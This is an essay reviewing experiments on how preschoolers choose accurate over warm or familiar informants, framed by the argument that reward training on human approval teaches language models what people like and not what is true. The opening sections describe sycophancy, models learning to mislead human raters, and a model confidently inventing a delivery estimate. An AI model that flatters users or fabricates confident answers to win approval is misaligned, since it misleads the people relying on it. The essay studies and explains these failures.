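# Children's selective trust in accurate informants over approving ones

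## What does it mean for a learner to separate approval from accuracy?

Young children learn most of their words and many facts from what other people tell them, though some of those people are mistaken and a few are deceitful. Since the early 2000s, developmental psychologists have run experiments on how children, mostly three- to six-year-olds, decide whom to believe, a subject they call selective trust. Some experiments involve speakers who have been right or wrong before, while others involve speakers who are kind, familiar or popular and examine what children do when the pleasant speaker and the accurate one disagree. The same contrast has come up in debates over language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers train them partly on human approval.

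Suppose a four-year-old girl is sitting at a table with two women, Ruth and Clara. Ruth has correctly named a spoon, a bottle and a shoe. Clara called the spoon a duck and the shoe a truck, but she has smiled at the girl throughout and called her drawing the best she has ever seen. The women then name a toy that the girl has never seen before. Ruth calls it a blicket, and Clara calls it a fendle. The girl cannot work out the name by looking at the toy, so she has to rely on what she knows about the two women.

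### The approval objection and the reply

A reward-trained model is a language model that developers have trained with reinforcement learning to give more answers that earn a high score. The score may come from checking the answer itself, such as by running code, or from a reward model. A reward model is a second network that developers train on people's choices between answers, so that its scores stand in for human approval.

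The approval objection concerns scores that stand in for approval. It goes like this:

1. Training by reward makes a learner produce more of whatever has earned reward.
2. When the reward comes from human feedback, what earns it is people's approval of an answer.
3. People approve of some false answers and disapprove of some true ones, because they cannot always tell, or because the false answer is more agreeable or more confident.
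4. In those cases the reward favours the approved answer, and nothing else in the feedback favours the true one.
5. So the learner learns what people approve of, and not what is true of the world.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) opens with the example of a model that is asked when a parcel will arrive. The model has no access to the shipping records but answers "3-5 business days" anyway because, on DeVilling's account, raters mark down answers that admit ignorance. DeVilling holds that these preference signals carry no information about truth at all.

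That is too strong, because raters know a good deal, and one reason they prefer an answer is that they can see it is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that developers typically tell raters to rank answers for honesty or truthfulness, among other things, so part of the reward depends on how the world is. They conclude that the training gives a model the function of saying true things, even if it often fails. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar argument, that feedback tends to eliminate inapt answers because they are inapt. If this is right, step 5 does not follow as it stands. It follows only that the learner tracks the truth about as far as its judges can see it, and past that point tracks what they like.

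In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) expects feedback from preference judgements to improve conversational fit sooner than it improves "answerability", meaning the extent to which errors about the world can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. A proof checker that rewards bad proofs has been badly specified, but a reward learned from preferences may favour agreement because it accurately reflects raters who favour agreement, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

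The evidence is mixed on how often approval and truth diverge. In one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training models on a reward that tracked the correct answer increased correctness, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. By contrast, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three sets of preference data in which the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, often where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also gives preference training a secondary role in producing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth.

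The reply to the objection is that children also learn amid smiles, corrections and praise, yet they seem to check who is right. Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010), in *Children's Selective Learning from Others*, borrow an argument for this from the philosopher Donald Davidson: children pick up so much language from games, stories and pretence that they cannot be depending on the people around them to tell the truth. They also describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds stood at the top of a sloping walkway with their mothers at the bottom. The mothers either clapped and urged the child down or wagged a finger and warned of a fall. The toddlers followed this advice when they could not tell whether they would manage the slope, but ignored encouragement when it was plainly too steep and warnings when it was plainly easy.

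A toddler can overrule her mother's encouragement based on what she sees. The girl with the blue toy can't do this, because nothing she can see will tell her what it is called. To cover her case, the reply needs evidence that children can judge how reliable speakers are. Even that evidence would leave open whether this ability has much to do with the effects of reward.

### Epistemic vigilance

In this literature, an informant is anyone or anything that tells the learner something, such as a person, a puppet or a machine. Testimony is what the informant says, treated as a source of belief. Selective trust is a preference for asking or believing one informant over another because of some cue, such as a record of naming things correctly.

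Epistemic vigilance is the wider notion. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the term for the mental mechanisms that guard a listener against the risk of being misinformed by others. They think humans must have such mechanisms because speakers and listeners want different things from communication. The listener wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to affect the listener in some way, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better. Without any defence, listening might do the listener more harm than good.

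Sperber and colleagues contrast vigilance with blind trust, but they don't mean distrust by it. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move easily among strangers because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else.

A listener can be vigilant about the content of a message or about its source. The toddlers on the slope were checking content against what they could see. Content can also clash with what a listener already believes. Someone who thinks Gil is a doctor and then hears from Lucy that he is 22 has to doubt either what Lucy said or that Gil is a doctor. As for the source, a reliable informant is competent, meaning she has genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. Competence and benevolence can both vary with the subject and the occasion.

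Ruth's record is evidence of competence, but it is less clear what Clara's smiles show. Niceness differs from benevolence in this sense, since a kind speaker may have nothing true to offer and a flatterer is nice for strategic reasons. Still, warmth is some sign of goodwill, and a reliable source needs goodwill as well as competence. A child who favours Clara may be giving warmth more weight than it deserves, rather than confusing charm with knowledge.

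In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), Oktar and colleagues model this kind of weighing in adults by splitting a speaker's motivation into intentions and incentives. If L is what the listener gains by taking the advice and S is what the speaker gains, the speaker aims at λL + (1 − λ)S, where λ runs from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. When λ is near 1, the advice is a fair guide to the listener's interests whatever the speaker stands to earn. When λ is near 0, a large S is enough to explain why the speaker gave the advice, so it is a poor guide to the listener's interests. They tested 626 adults on scenarios of this sort. In one, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card and would receive a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. People believed the recommendation less as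 the bonus grew, but the bonus reduced their belief less when they thought the adviser was benevolent. So an adult has good reason to care about a speaker's attitude towards her, at least where the speaker has something to gain. In the blue toy example, neither woman has anything to gain, and Clara's goodwill cannot make up for not knowing the word.

### Four things that go by the name of approval

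Clara's warmth is easy to confuse with the other things she does at the same time. It is a way of treating the listener, so it is neither true nor false, and it bears on accuracy only insofar as it reflects benevolence.

Agreement with a claim is different from approval. If several bystanders had agreed with Clara about the toy, that could be good evidence that she was right, provided they knew something about such toys and had not merely copied one another. A child who goes along with a majority may well be trying to find out what is true.

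Praise of someone's work is a form of testimony. If Clara praises a girl's drawing, her remark can be right or wrong, and the girl could in principle ask whether Clara looked at it properly or says the same to everyone. Praise is accurate when it matches the quality of the work, so deserved praise is both approving and accurate.

The reward used in training is a score that changes the learner, making some answers more likely. A model in training does not receive it as a remark that it might doubt. Children get something similar when a smile makes them more likely to repeat a word. The same "well done" can be both a claim about a child's drawing and a reward for making it, which is part of why comparing children with models is difficult. The approval objection is about reward, while most of the experiments with children are about warmth, agreement and praise.

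Writers on language models make similar distinctions when the model gives the approval. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy only as endorsing a user's false belief, and note that others use the word more broadly to include emotional validation, reluctance to push back, and praising work more than it deserves.

### Three things that separating could mean

In the weakest sense, separating approval from accuracy means judging the two differently. The girl can say that Clara is nicer and that Ruth is better at names. A more demanding sense requires her to believe the accurate source when the two conflict, so that she says "blicket". It could also mean discounting praise she has not earned. If she knows that she rushed the drawing, she can enjoy hearing that it is wonderful without taking that as a reason to draw the next one the same way.

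A child could do any of these without the others. She might know that Clara gets names wrong and still say "fendle" to please her. Or she might agree with Ruth about every object on the table and still believe that the drawing was a masterpiece, as many adults would. Most experiments with children test which source the child believes when two sources conflict. The approval objection is about discounting, because it concerns how a learner interprets its own reward.

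### The conflicting-informants task

The usual test is the conflicting-informants task. Koenig and Harris (2005) used it in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, and Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) fully describe a filmed version in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*.

The procedure begins with a familiarisation phase, in which the child learns how the informants differ. Pasquini and colleagues showed children two women sitting at a table in plain shirts of different colours. A man put down a familiar object, such as a brush, and asked each woman to name it. One called it a brush and the other called it a plate. They did this with four objects. The woman in pink was accurate for half of the children and the woman in yellow for the other half, so that a preference for one colour would not be mistaken for trust in accuracy.

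The children then saw four objects they were unlikely to know, such as a toilet flapper and a sprinkler head. Before each clip, the experimenter asked which woman the child would like to ask for the object's name (the ask question). In the clip, the women gave different made-up names, such as "danu" and "modi". The experimenter then repeated both names and asked the child which one was right (the endorse question). The children also had to say which woman had not been very good at answering, a question that comes close to testing judgement alone.

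A child who guesses will pick the accurate informant half the time, and will pick her on all four trials one time in sixteen. Because four answers from one child are weak evidence, researchers compare a group's average with chance, which is two trials out of four. A statistically significant preference can still be modest. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew only that one speaker was more confident sided with her on 2.35 trials out of 4, or 58.8 per cent (p = .033). When the confident speaker also had a record of errors, the average dropped to 1.62, which is below chance.

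In the basic task, the informants differ only in accuracy, so a preference for the accurate one shows that children notice accuracy when no other cue competes with it. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, children from the age of four also favour informants who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer. To find out whether children give more weight to accuracy or approval, an experimenter needs a crossed design that pairs an accurate informant who doesn't show approval with an inaccurate one who does.

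*Selective Trust in Preschoolers* reviews 45 studies from 2008 to 2018, of which 28 used the classic contrast between two informants and 11 presented a single informant, whom the child could believe or not. Single-informant studies show whether a child will reject what a speaker says when there is nobody better to ask. Children also want a source to be informative as well as accurate. In an experiment in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character spoke only in tautologies, which cannot be false, and the other made informative statements that the children could not check. By age five, children consistently preferred to ask and believe the informative character.

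*(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* criticizes the task, citing work in which children as a group sided with the accurate informant, but individual children's choices shifted with the order of presentation, their mood, or a wish to be silly. A forced choice also cannot distinguish a child who trusts Ruth from one who doubts both women but doubts Ruth slightly less. The averages are decent evidence of what children of a given age tend to do, but much weaker evidence of why a particular child chose one informant over the other.

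## Do young children notice false statements and reject them?

Before children can distrust someone for calling a spoon a duck, they have to notice that the name was wrong. Infants seem to notice such errors before they can say much themselves. Koenig and Echols (2003), in *Infants' Understanding of False Labeling Events*, showed 16-month-olds familiar objects while a speaker named them correctly or incorrectly, and measured where and how long the infants looked. They looked longer at a person who used wrong names than at one who used right ones. A loudspeaker playing wrong names did not hold their attention in the same way, so they may have expected people in particular to match words to things. Mascaro and Morin (2014), in *Gullible's travel*, review other studies that found some sensitivity to mismatches between words and objects as early as nine months.

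Looking longer is weak evidence that an infant takes a statement to be false, since the mismatch between a familiar word and a familiar sight might be enough to make her stare. Denial is better evidence, because a child who answers "no" to "that's a ball" is responding to what someone said about the object. In *Origins of verbal logic*, Pea (1982) adapted sentence verification, a method in which a researcher makes true and false statements and records whether the listener accepts or denies them. Two- and three-year-olds spontaneously corrected the false statements and affirmed the true ones. Pea took this to mean that they already knew something about truth conditions, the rules that determine whether a sentence fits the world.

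Small children often say "no", but mostly not to dispute whether something is true. In an earlier thesis, *The development of negation in early child language* (1978), Pea found that the uses of "no" emerge in a regular order. Children first reject things they don't want, then remark on changes around them, such as an object's disappearance, and only later deny that a statement is true. Two-year-olds begin to use "no" in this last way at about the time they start to combine words into sentences. Pea also predicted that children would take longer to accept true negative statements, such as "that's not a ball" said of a shoe, but the evidence for this was only suggestive.

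Some toddlers say false things playfully. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, cite an observer's note about a 21-month-old who pointed to a cup of milk, called it beer, laughed, and added "Beer no!"

### What a two-year-old does with "it's not true"

A child can correct a speaker without having a concept of falsity. Vervet and rhesus monkeys respond less to the calls of an animal that has repeatedly misled them, but they could simply be disregarding its calls. A child might likewise treat a wrong statement as useless, or as bad English, without thinking of it as false. Mascaro and Morin tested this using the fact that a false statement still carries information. If a coin is in one of two boxes, and a statement that it's in the white one is false, the coin must be in the other. Someone who thought the statement merely useless would have to guess.

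An experimenter pretended to hide a coin in one of two boxes. A puppet said which box the coin was in, and the experimenter told the child that this was not true. Ten of 13 two-year-olds chose the puppet's box anyway, though with so few children this result was not statistically significant (p = .09). Eleven of the same 13 chose correctly when the experimenter told them which box the coin was not in, so the word "not" was not the problem. The children may not yet have understood the word "true".

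Three-year-olds did much better, with 23 of 32 choosing the box that the puppet had not indicated. When the experimenter confirmed what the puppet said, 16 of the 17 children in that version followed the puppet. Another 18 three-year-olds, who heard that the puppet was "mistaken", found the right box 86 per cent of the time. Four-year-olds could handle a second layer of correction. When they heard that an elephant thought a frog was mistaken, but that the elephant was actually mistaken, they went to the frog's box on 73 per cent of trials.

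So most three-year-olds can infer how things are from knowing that a statement is false. In these experiments, they did not have to discover that it was false, because the experimenter told them. He was also visibly working the puppet, which gave the children good reason to take his word over the puppet's.

### When the child has seen otherwise

Young children can recognize a false statement without an adult's help when they have evidence of their own. In *The ontogenesis of trust*, Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004) had children listen to informants who made accurate or inaccurate statements. Most four-year-olds expected the informants to remain accurate or inaccurate, and believed the accurate one about things they could not check. But when this informant contradicted something the children had seen for themselves, they ignored him. The toddlers on the sloping walkway had treated their mothers'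 advice in much the same way.

Three-year-olds do reject some false statements, even though those in these experiments were less selective in trusting the reliable informant. In several studies collected in Mascaro and Morin's chapter, three-year-olds rejected a confident speaker's statement because it contradicted what they could see or remember. In one study where the statement conflicted with their memory, they rejected it only after some experience of the speaker's unreliability, presumably because children are easier to talk out of a memory than out of something they can see.

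Children's own evidence is often less conclusive than a look inside a box. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, preschoolers heard an informant endorse one of two blocks as better at activating a machine, and also watched both blocks being tried. When one block worked every time and the informant had endorsed the other, most children chose the block that worked. Their conclusions also varied with the informant's confidence and the strength of the pattern. Children who had seen data that conflicted with her advice were less likely to try a new block she recommended than children who had seen no data. This is some evidence that when children doubt one of an informant's statements, they also become more doubtful of her next one.

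What children say in such experiments may differ from what they believe. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an adult's surprising claim for themselves and found that it was wrong. Between 29 and 43 per cent of them, depending on which kind of experimenter they had met, still endorsed the claim afterwards. They may have agreed out of politeness, as adults do. If so, an experimenter who asks only whether children endorse a statement will count some who don't believe it as believers. Games with a hidden prize reduce this problem, because a child who searches in the wrong place out of politeness misses the prize.

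### A speaker who is wrong every time

Jaswal and colleagues (2010) used a hiding game with three-year-olds. An adult hid a sticker under one of two cups, and children could keep the sticker if they found it. For one group of 16 children, the adult said that the sticker was under one cup when it was under the other. The adult did this eight times with each child, using new pairs of coloured cups, and each time the child saw whether the search had succeeded. According to a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*, nine of the 16 children never found the sticker. Even after seven false statements, they looked where the adult told them to on the eighth try.

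The nine children who missed all eight stickers were neither guessing nor aware that the adult was always wrong. A child who ignored the adult and guessed between the two cups would miss all eight about once in 256 games. One who had realized the adult was always wrong would do better than chance, because the other cup always had the sticker.

Other three-year-olds saw the adult place an arrow on the empty cup without saying anything about the sticker. They too searched the wrong cup at first, but they quickly learned to choose the other one. So three-year-olds could learn to do the opposite of what an adult's cue suggested, but they had particular difficulty when the cue was spoken. In a second experiment, children who could both see and hear the deceptive speaker were more likely to be misled than those who could only hear her. Jaswal and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds have a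 specific bias to trust what people say, especially people they can see, beyond a general trust in people.

Pointing has a similar effect. Couillard and Woodward (1999) had three- and four-year-olds look for a sticker under one of two bowls after an adult pointed to the empty one. The children knew that the adult was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they missed it. They saw where the sticker was after each round, but after ten rounds the youngest had still not learned to choose the other bowl. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* reports that they were less likely to keep making this mistake when the adult placed a marker on the empty bowl instead of pointing.

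The same paper raises a doubt about what the arrow and marker results show. A three-year-old knows what pointing and "it's under the red cup" mean, but she has no settled idea of what it means to put a marker on a bowl. If the sticker keeps turning up in the other place, she can conclude that the marker means "not here" and find the stickers while still trusting the woman who put it there. On this reading, speech and pointing keep misleading her because their meanings are fixed, so she can make sense of the failures only if she stops believing the woman. Both readings assume that children find it hard to stop believing someone, but they differ on whether the children in the arrow group ever did so.

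Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013) ran five studies with a total of 212 three- and four-year-olds. In four of them, a Big Bad Wolf puppet advised the child on which of two boxes held a sticker. Three-year-olds failed to reject his advice consistently, whatever form it took, including unfamiliar signals. They did better in the fifth study, when they believed they were responding to a mechanical cue instead of the wolf. These results count against a bias specific to words, and suggest that three-year-olds struggle to reject advice when they sense that someone is trying to tell them something.

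Mascaro and Morin compare two studies in which preschoolers had to interpret an ambiguous request. Children followed the speaker's pointing 97.9 per cent of the time when it was plainly meant for them, and 12.5 per cent of the time when the speaker made it look less deliberate. The studies came from different laboratories, so the exact size of the gap is not very meaningful, but differences in procedure alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

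The bias towards accepting testimony persists past age four. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) had children aged four to nine search for rewards using testimony that varied in reliability. The children were sensitive to how uncertain the testimony was from trial to trial, but they still tended to accept it, particularly when it was uncertain. Older children may therefore believe a speaker by default when her reliability is in doubt.

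### Mistakes and lies

In most of these games the adult was deceiving the child, and deception is harder for a listener to deal with than error. A speaker who is mistaken about the cups may be right once she has looked. A deceiver already knows where the sticker is and misleads the child on purpose, so the child has to consider what the speaker wants her to believe. Children also get little practice at detecting lies, because American adults report telling fewer than two a day and no simple sign in face or manner reliably gives a liar away. But three-year-olds have trouble with more than deception, since they are also slow to suspect honest mistakes and keep trusting speakers who make them.

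Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, separated the things a child has to understand about a deceiver. They tested children aged three to five in three studies. In the first, children heard from a benevolent communicator and a malevolent one, and even three-year-olds preferred the benevolent one's testimony. A child can do this just by avoiding someone nasty, without thinking that the nasty person says false things.

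The second study introduced a communicator as a liar, so children had to understand that what the liar said was false. Children showed this understanding only from the age of four. Three-year-olds may well know that lying is bad and that liars should be avoided, without inferring that the sticker is in the other box.

In the third study, children learned only that the communicator intended to deceive them, not that the communicator was a liar. They had to work out that someone with this aim would say something untrue. Children began to do this at around four and kept improving through age five. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that avoiding malevolent communicators, understanding that a lie is false and understanding the intention behind it are distinct components of vigilance that develop at different times.

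*The Development of Distrust* (Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman, 2011) examined how children of different ages act on what they know about a deceiver. According to New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?*, 90 children aged three to five played a game in which they had to find which of two boxes contained stickers. They first watched videos of adults advising other players, in which a "helper" pointed to the correct box and a "tricker" pointed to the wrong one. The children then received advice themselves.

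Three-year-olds tended to accept all advice, whether it came from helpers or trickers. Four-year-olds were more sceptical, but they were no more inclined to take a helper's advice than a tricker's, even though they distinguished between the two when the researchers asked about them. Five-year-olds systematically preferred the helpers' advice. For about a year, then, a child may be able to identify a tricker but fail to use that knowledge when it would win her a sticker.

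The three-year-olds in Vanderbilt and colleagues' study seem more gullible than those in Mascaro and Sperber's first study, who preferred a benevolent communicator to a malevolent one. This is probably because Vanderbilt and colleagues gave each child one adviser at a time. A child who has both a nice and a nasty informant can avoid the nasty one by going to the nice one, but a child who has only a tricker must reject the only advice she has to avoid being misled.

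### Why the abilities come apart

Suppose Clara is alone with the girl, holds up a spoon, and calls it a duck. To notice the error, the girl has to compare a word she knows with an object she can see, and a child of 16 months can do something like this. To doubt the statement, she has to keep Clara's claim in mind without accepting it, and judge it by what she sees. Three-year-olds can usually do that. Clara then says there is a sticker under the red cup. The girl can see nothing that contradicts this. To distrust Clara, she has to use the mistake about the spoon as a reason to suspect that this plausible statement is also false, and act on that suspicion. Many children cannot do this before four or five when nobody else is there to ask.

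One explanation is that younger children suspect the speaker but lack the self-control to go against her. Children's executive abilities, which let them hold back a habitual response, improve at around four, and Mascaro and Morin allow that they play a part. But they point out that Heyman and colleagues found no robust correlation between children's ability to resist deceptive advice and their scores on tests of self-control. Three-year-olds also have enough self-control to reject a confident speaker when they have seen for themselves that she is wrong.

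Three-year-olds can treat a statement as false even if they fail the standard false-belief tasks, as many do. In one of these tasks, a child discovers that a sweet box contains pencils and must recognise that a person could wrongly believe there were sweets in it. In Mascaro and Morin's coin experiments, only 5 of the 32 three-year-olds passed this task, but 23 rejected the statement that was "not true".

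Mascaro and Morin prefer a third account, in which young children are "optimist epistemologists" who have the necessary abilities but seldom use them because they expect people to tell the truth. Some of the best evidence for this comes from what children remember. Three-year-olds who had heard that a puppet was mistaken were right 92 per cent of the time about which box it had touched, but only 67 per cent of the time about which box it had said the coin was in. Many seemed to have corrected the puppet's statement in retrospect to make it true. Mascaro and Morin treat the result as tentative, because knowing the right answer may have interfered with the children's memory and the two questions were worded somewhat differently.

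A rough calculation shows how optimism could keep a child trusting a deceptive adult in the sticker game. Suppose that 49 of every 50 statements she has heard were true, and that she weights this experience as 50 statements. Seven falsehoods in a row would lower her estimate that the next statement is true only to 49 in 57, or 86 per cent, so it would still make sense to look where the adult told her. She has no such experience with arrows on cups. If she starts with the equivalent of one accurate arrow and one inaccurate one, seven more inaccurate arrows would lower her estimate to 1 in 9. The calculation assumes that she judges the adult by other people's honesty, whereas a warier listener would judge each person separately. Three-year-olds can do this to some extent, since they favour one of two speakers based on past accuracy, so the calculation cannot explain everything they do.

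Optimism would also explain why three-year-olds are so bad at deceiving others. Mascaro and Morin describe children of this age who announce where they are going to hide in hide-and-seek, or who count with their eyes open, though they can put an object where another person can't see it. In one experiment they reviewed, three-year-olds learned to mislead an opponent by turning an arrow, and could then do it by pointing. They had been able to make the deceptive gesture all along, but apparently lacked the idea of using it to deceive.

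Mascaro and Morin suggest that the optimism fades at around four because children then spend more time with other children, whose interests conflict with theirs more often than a parent's do. A small child depends on a few adults for food, comfort and information, and gains little by doubting them. The timing fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because much else changes at that age.

The trust account affects how to interpret the conflicting-informants task. When Ruth says "blicket" and Clara says "fendle", the girl can side with Ruth without concluding that Clara has said something false, because Ruth has given her another answer to accept. A three-year-old who reliably chooses Ruth may still believe Clara when Ruth isn't there.

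## Do children keep track of who has been right?

To prefer Ruth to Clara, the girl has to notice the naming mistake, remember which woman made it, and use that memory when the two disagree about a toy she has never seen. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) tested whether three- and four-year-olds do this, using the conflicting-informants task, in which one speaker named familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly. The children were good at saying which speaker had named things correctly. Those who identified the reliable or unreliable speaker in both of two tasks then accepted new names from the reliable one. They were judging the speakers against words they already knew, so they did not need anyone else's opinion of who was better.

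Koenig and Harris followed this up with three experiments on 119 preschoolers, reported in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*. In the first, children watched a film of two strangers naming three familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Four-year-olds predicted that the accurate speaker would be right again, chose to ask her about new objects, and accepted her names for them. Three-year-olds did none of this reliably. In the second, one speaker knew the names of familiar objects and the other admitted that she did not. Both age groups preferred the speaker who knew. In the third, children also took into account how the speakers had named objects when those speakers showed them what new objects were for.

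Koenig and Harris suggested that three-year-olds coped with ignorance but not with error because of their limited grasp of false belief. Children usually understand that a person can lack knowledge before they understand that a person can believe something untrue. A three-year-old can make sense of "I don't know" but may be confused by a woman who keeps calling spoons ducks. A simpler possibility is that the three-year-olds had mixed up the two strangers.

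### What a single error costs

Pasquini and colleagues tested both explanations. To make the two women easier to tell apart, they referred to each by the colour of her shirt, kept her in the same seat and added a fourth familiar object. With these changes, three-year-olds did prefer the accurate woman, which supports the explanation that children this age had trouble telling the women apart. Birch, Vauthier and Bloom (2008) also found this preference in three-year-olds.

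The evidence for the false-belief explanation was weaker. Each child took a false-belief test, and the 18 who got every question wrong still averaged 7 out of 10 on the trust questions when one woman was always right and the other always wrong. Guessing would give 5. Once the researchers allowed for age, false-belief scores did not predict trust. The test was hard, though, since even four-year-olds did no better than chance on it, and Pasquini and colleagues mention unpublished data in which the two abilities were related.

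Pasquini and colleagues mainly wanted to know what sort of record children keep. A child could trust anyone who has ever been right, distrust anyone who has ever been wrong, or compare how often each person errs. A child using any of these rules would prefer the same woman when one is always right and the other always wrong. Few people outside a laboratory are so consistent, so the researchers also made films in which both women had mixed records. The table shows how often children accepted the name that the more accurate woman gave to a new object, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

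| Familiar objects each woman named correctly, out of four | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 against 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 3 against 1 | 51% | 62% |

The four-year-olds were reliably above chance in every row, but the three-year-olds only in the first two. In both the 4-against-1 film and the 3-against-0 film, one woman made three more errors than the other. A child who compared error totals would treat the two films alike, but the three-year-olds preferred the better woman only when she had made no errors. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds trust everyone at first and class a speaker as untrustworthy as soon as she makes a mistake. When the experimenter asked which of two women who had both erred was "not very good", some of the children,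 mostly three-year-olds, balked because they thought this was true of both.

One result doesn't fit the idea that three-year-olds distrust a speaker after a single mistake. After the 3-against-1 film, they correctly answered 68 per cent of the questions about who had been good at naming, which is better than chance. They may have noticed that one woman was better but not used this when they chose a name. The result could also be a fluke, since the experiment included only 22 three-year-olds. Pasquini and colleagues have no explanation for it.

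In the films, three-year-olds were unforgiving of errors, but an error only removed a woman's advantage over the other speaker. Three-year-olds who saw both speakers make errors still chose one to believe, more or less at random. These results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the example of the three-year-old who followed an adult to the wrong cup eight times in a row.

Four-year-olds could have passed the first three kinds of film by trusting anyone who was always right and distrusting anyone who was always wrong. Neither rule applies in the 3-against-1 film, but they still favoured the better woman's names, though they showed no preference for asking her. Pasquini and colleagues propose that children keep a running count, with each speaker starting at zero and losing a point for every error. If so, children's preference should weaken as the gap in errors narrows. It did in the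 second experiment, where four-year-olds were more selective when the women were three errors apart than when they were two apart, but not in the first. But a child who tracked the proportion of errors would do equally well, because every woman named exactly four objects.

### Whether being right earns anything

If three-year-olds trust everyone until they hear a mistake, they should trust an accurate speaker no more than a neutral one. Corriveau, Meints and Harris, in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, tested this by adding a neutral woman. When the man in the film asked her what a spoon was called, she only said something like "Let me look at that". The 131 children, aged three or four, each saw one of three pairs of speakers: accurate and inaccurate, accurate and neutral, or inaccurate and neutral. They then answered 11 questions about whom to ask, whose names to accept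 and who had been better at naming. Guessing would give an average score of 5.5.

Three-year-olds averaged 7.6 when choosing between the accurate and inaccurate women, and 7.1 when choosing between the neutral and inaccurate women. They averaged 6.0 with the accurate and neutral women, which is not reliably better than guessing. Four-year-olds were above chance with all three pairs, and averaged 8.0 with the accurate and neutral women. So three-year-olds seem to trust a speaker less for making errors but not more for being accurate, while four-year-olds seem to do both.

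This fits the optimism that Mascaro and Morin describe, since a listener who already expects the truth learns little about a speaker from hearing it. It may also explain why the three-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's second experiment avoided the ignorant speaker. Admitting that you don't know what a ball is called gives a listener reason to doubt you, unlike asking for a closer look.

The evidence for this change between ages three and four is not very firm. The test of whether the age difference varied across the three pairs gave p = .07, short of the usual threshold for significance. Corriveau and colleagues also point out that the neutral woman failed to answer a direct question. Four-year-olds may therefore have preferred the accurate woman partly because the neutral one seemed unhelpful.

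### A week later

The films in these experiments take about two minutes, and children usually choose between the speakers straight afterwards. A preference for the accurate speaker would be of little use to them if it disappeared by the next day. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, tested 44 children immediately, the next day and a week later, without reminding them which woman had been accurate. Three-year-olds accepted the accurate woman's names on 78 per cent of trials at first and 67 per cent after a week. The four-year-olds' rate barely changed, from 80 to 78 per cent.

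The experimenter had asked these children at every session which woman was better at naming things, which may have helped them remember. In a second experiment, Corriveau and Harris asked that question only at the end, and both age groups still preferred the accurate woman a week later. This lasting preference also makes it less likely that the children took the other woman's errors for a joke, because a girl who thought Clara was only being silly about the spoon would have little reason to avoid her the following week.

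### Against age, familiarity and confidence

A good record can outweigh some other reasons for believing a person. Jaswal and Neely (2006), whose experiment Corriveau and colleagues describe, found that three- and four-year-olds trust an adult over another child when they know nothing else about the two. When the adult had been wrong and the child right, they trusted the child instead. Adults generally know more words than children, so trusting the adult is a sensible rule, but the preschoolers set it aside when they had better evidence about these two people.

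Younger children find familiarity harder to set aside. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) filmed pairs of teachers, one of whom the children knew from their own preschool or kindergarten class. Each teacher was familiar to some of the children and a stranger to the others, so a preference for the familiar one could not come from her looks or manner. All 61 children, aged three to five, began with a round of unknown objects, in which every age group preferred the familiar teacher. Half of the children then saw their teacher misname a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll while the stranger named them correctly. The other half saw the reverse. All of the children gave the correct names for these objects when the experimenter asked.

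When the children's own teacher had made the errors, five-year-olds went from accepting her answers on 79 per cent of trials to accepting them on 15 per cent. Four-year-olds went from 68 per cent to 52, which left them with no clear preference. Three-year-olds went from 66 per cent to 57, a change too small to be reliable.

When three-year-olds could go by familiarity, neither woman's errors seem to have made much difference to them. When the stranger made the mistakes, four-year-olds' preference for their teacher rose from 63 per cent to 93, but three-year-olds' stayed at just over 60 per cent. The three-year-olds might have had a good reason to stay loyal when their teacher made the mistakes, since four odd errors should count for little against months of being right. But that would not explain why the stranger's errors did not move them further towards their teacher.

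The three-year-olds also forgot their teacher's errors. Just after seeing her misname everything, they correctly answered 67 per cent of the questions about who had been good at naming the objects. After the trials with new objects, this fell to 27 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Corriveau and Harris think that the children misremembered what did not fit their idea of their teacher, much as the three-year-olds in Mascaro and Morin's experiment seemed to correct the puppet in retrospect. Some children excused her by saying that she had been "just pretending", but five-year-olds said this at least as often as three-year-olds did, so it cannot explain the difference between the age groups. All these comparisons involve groups of only ten or eleven children.

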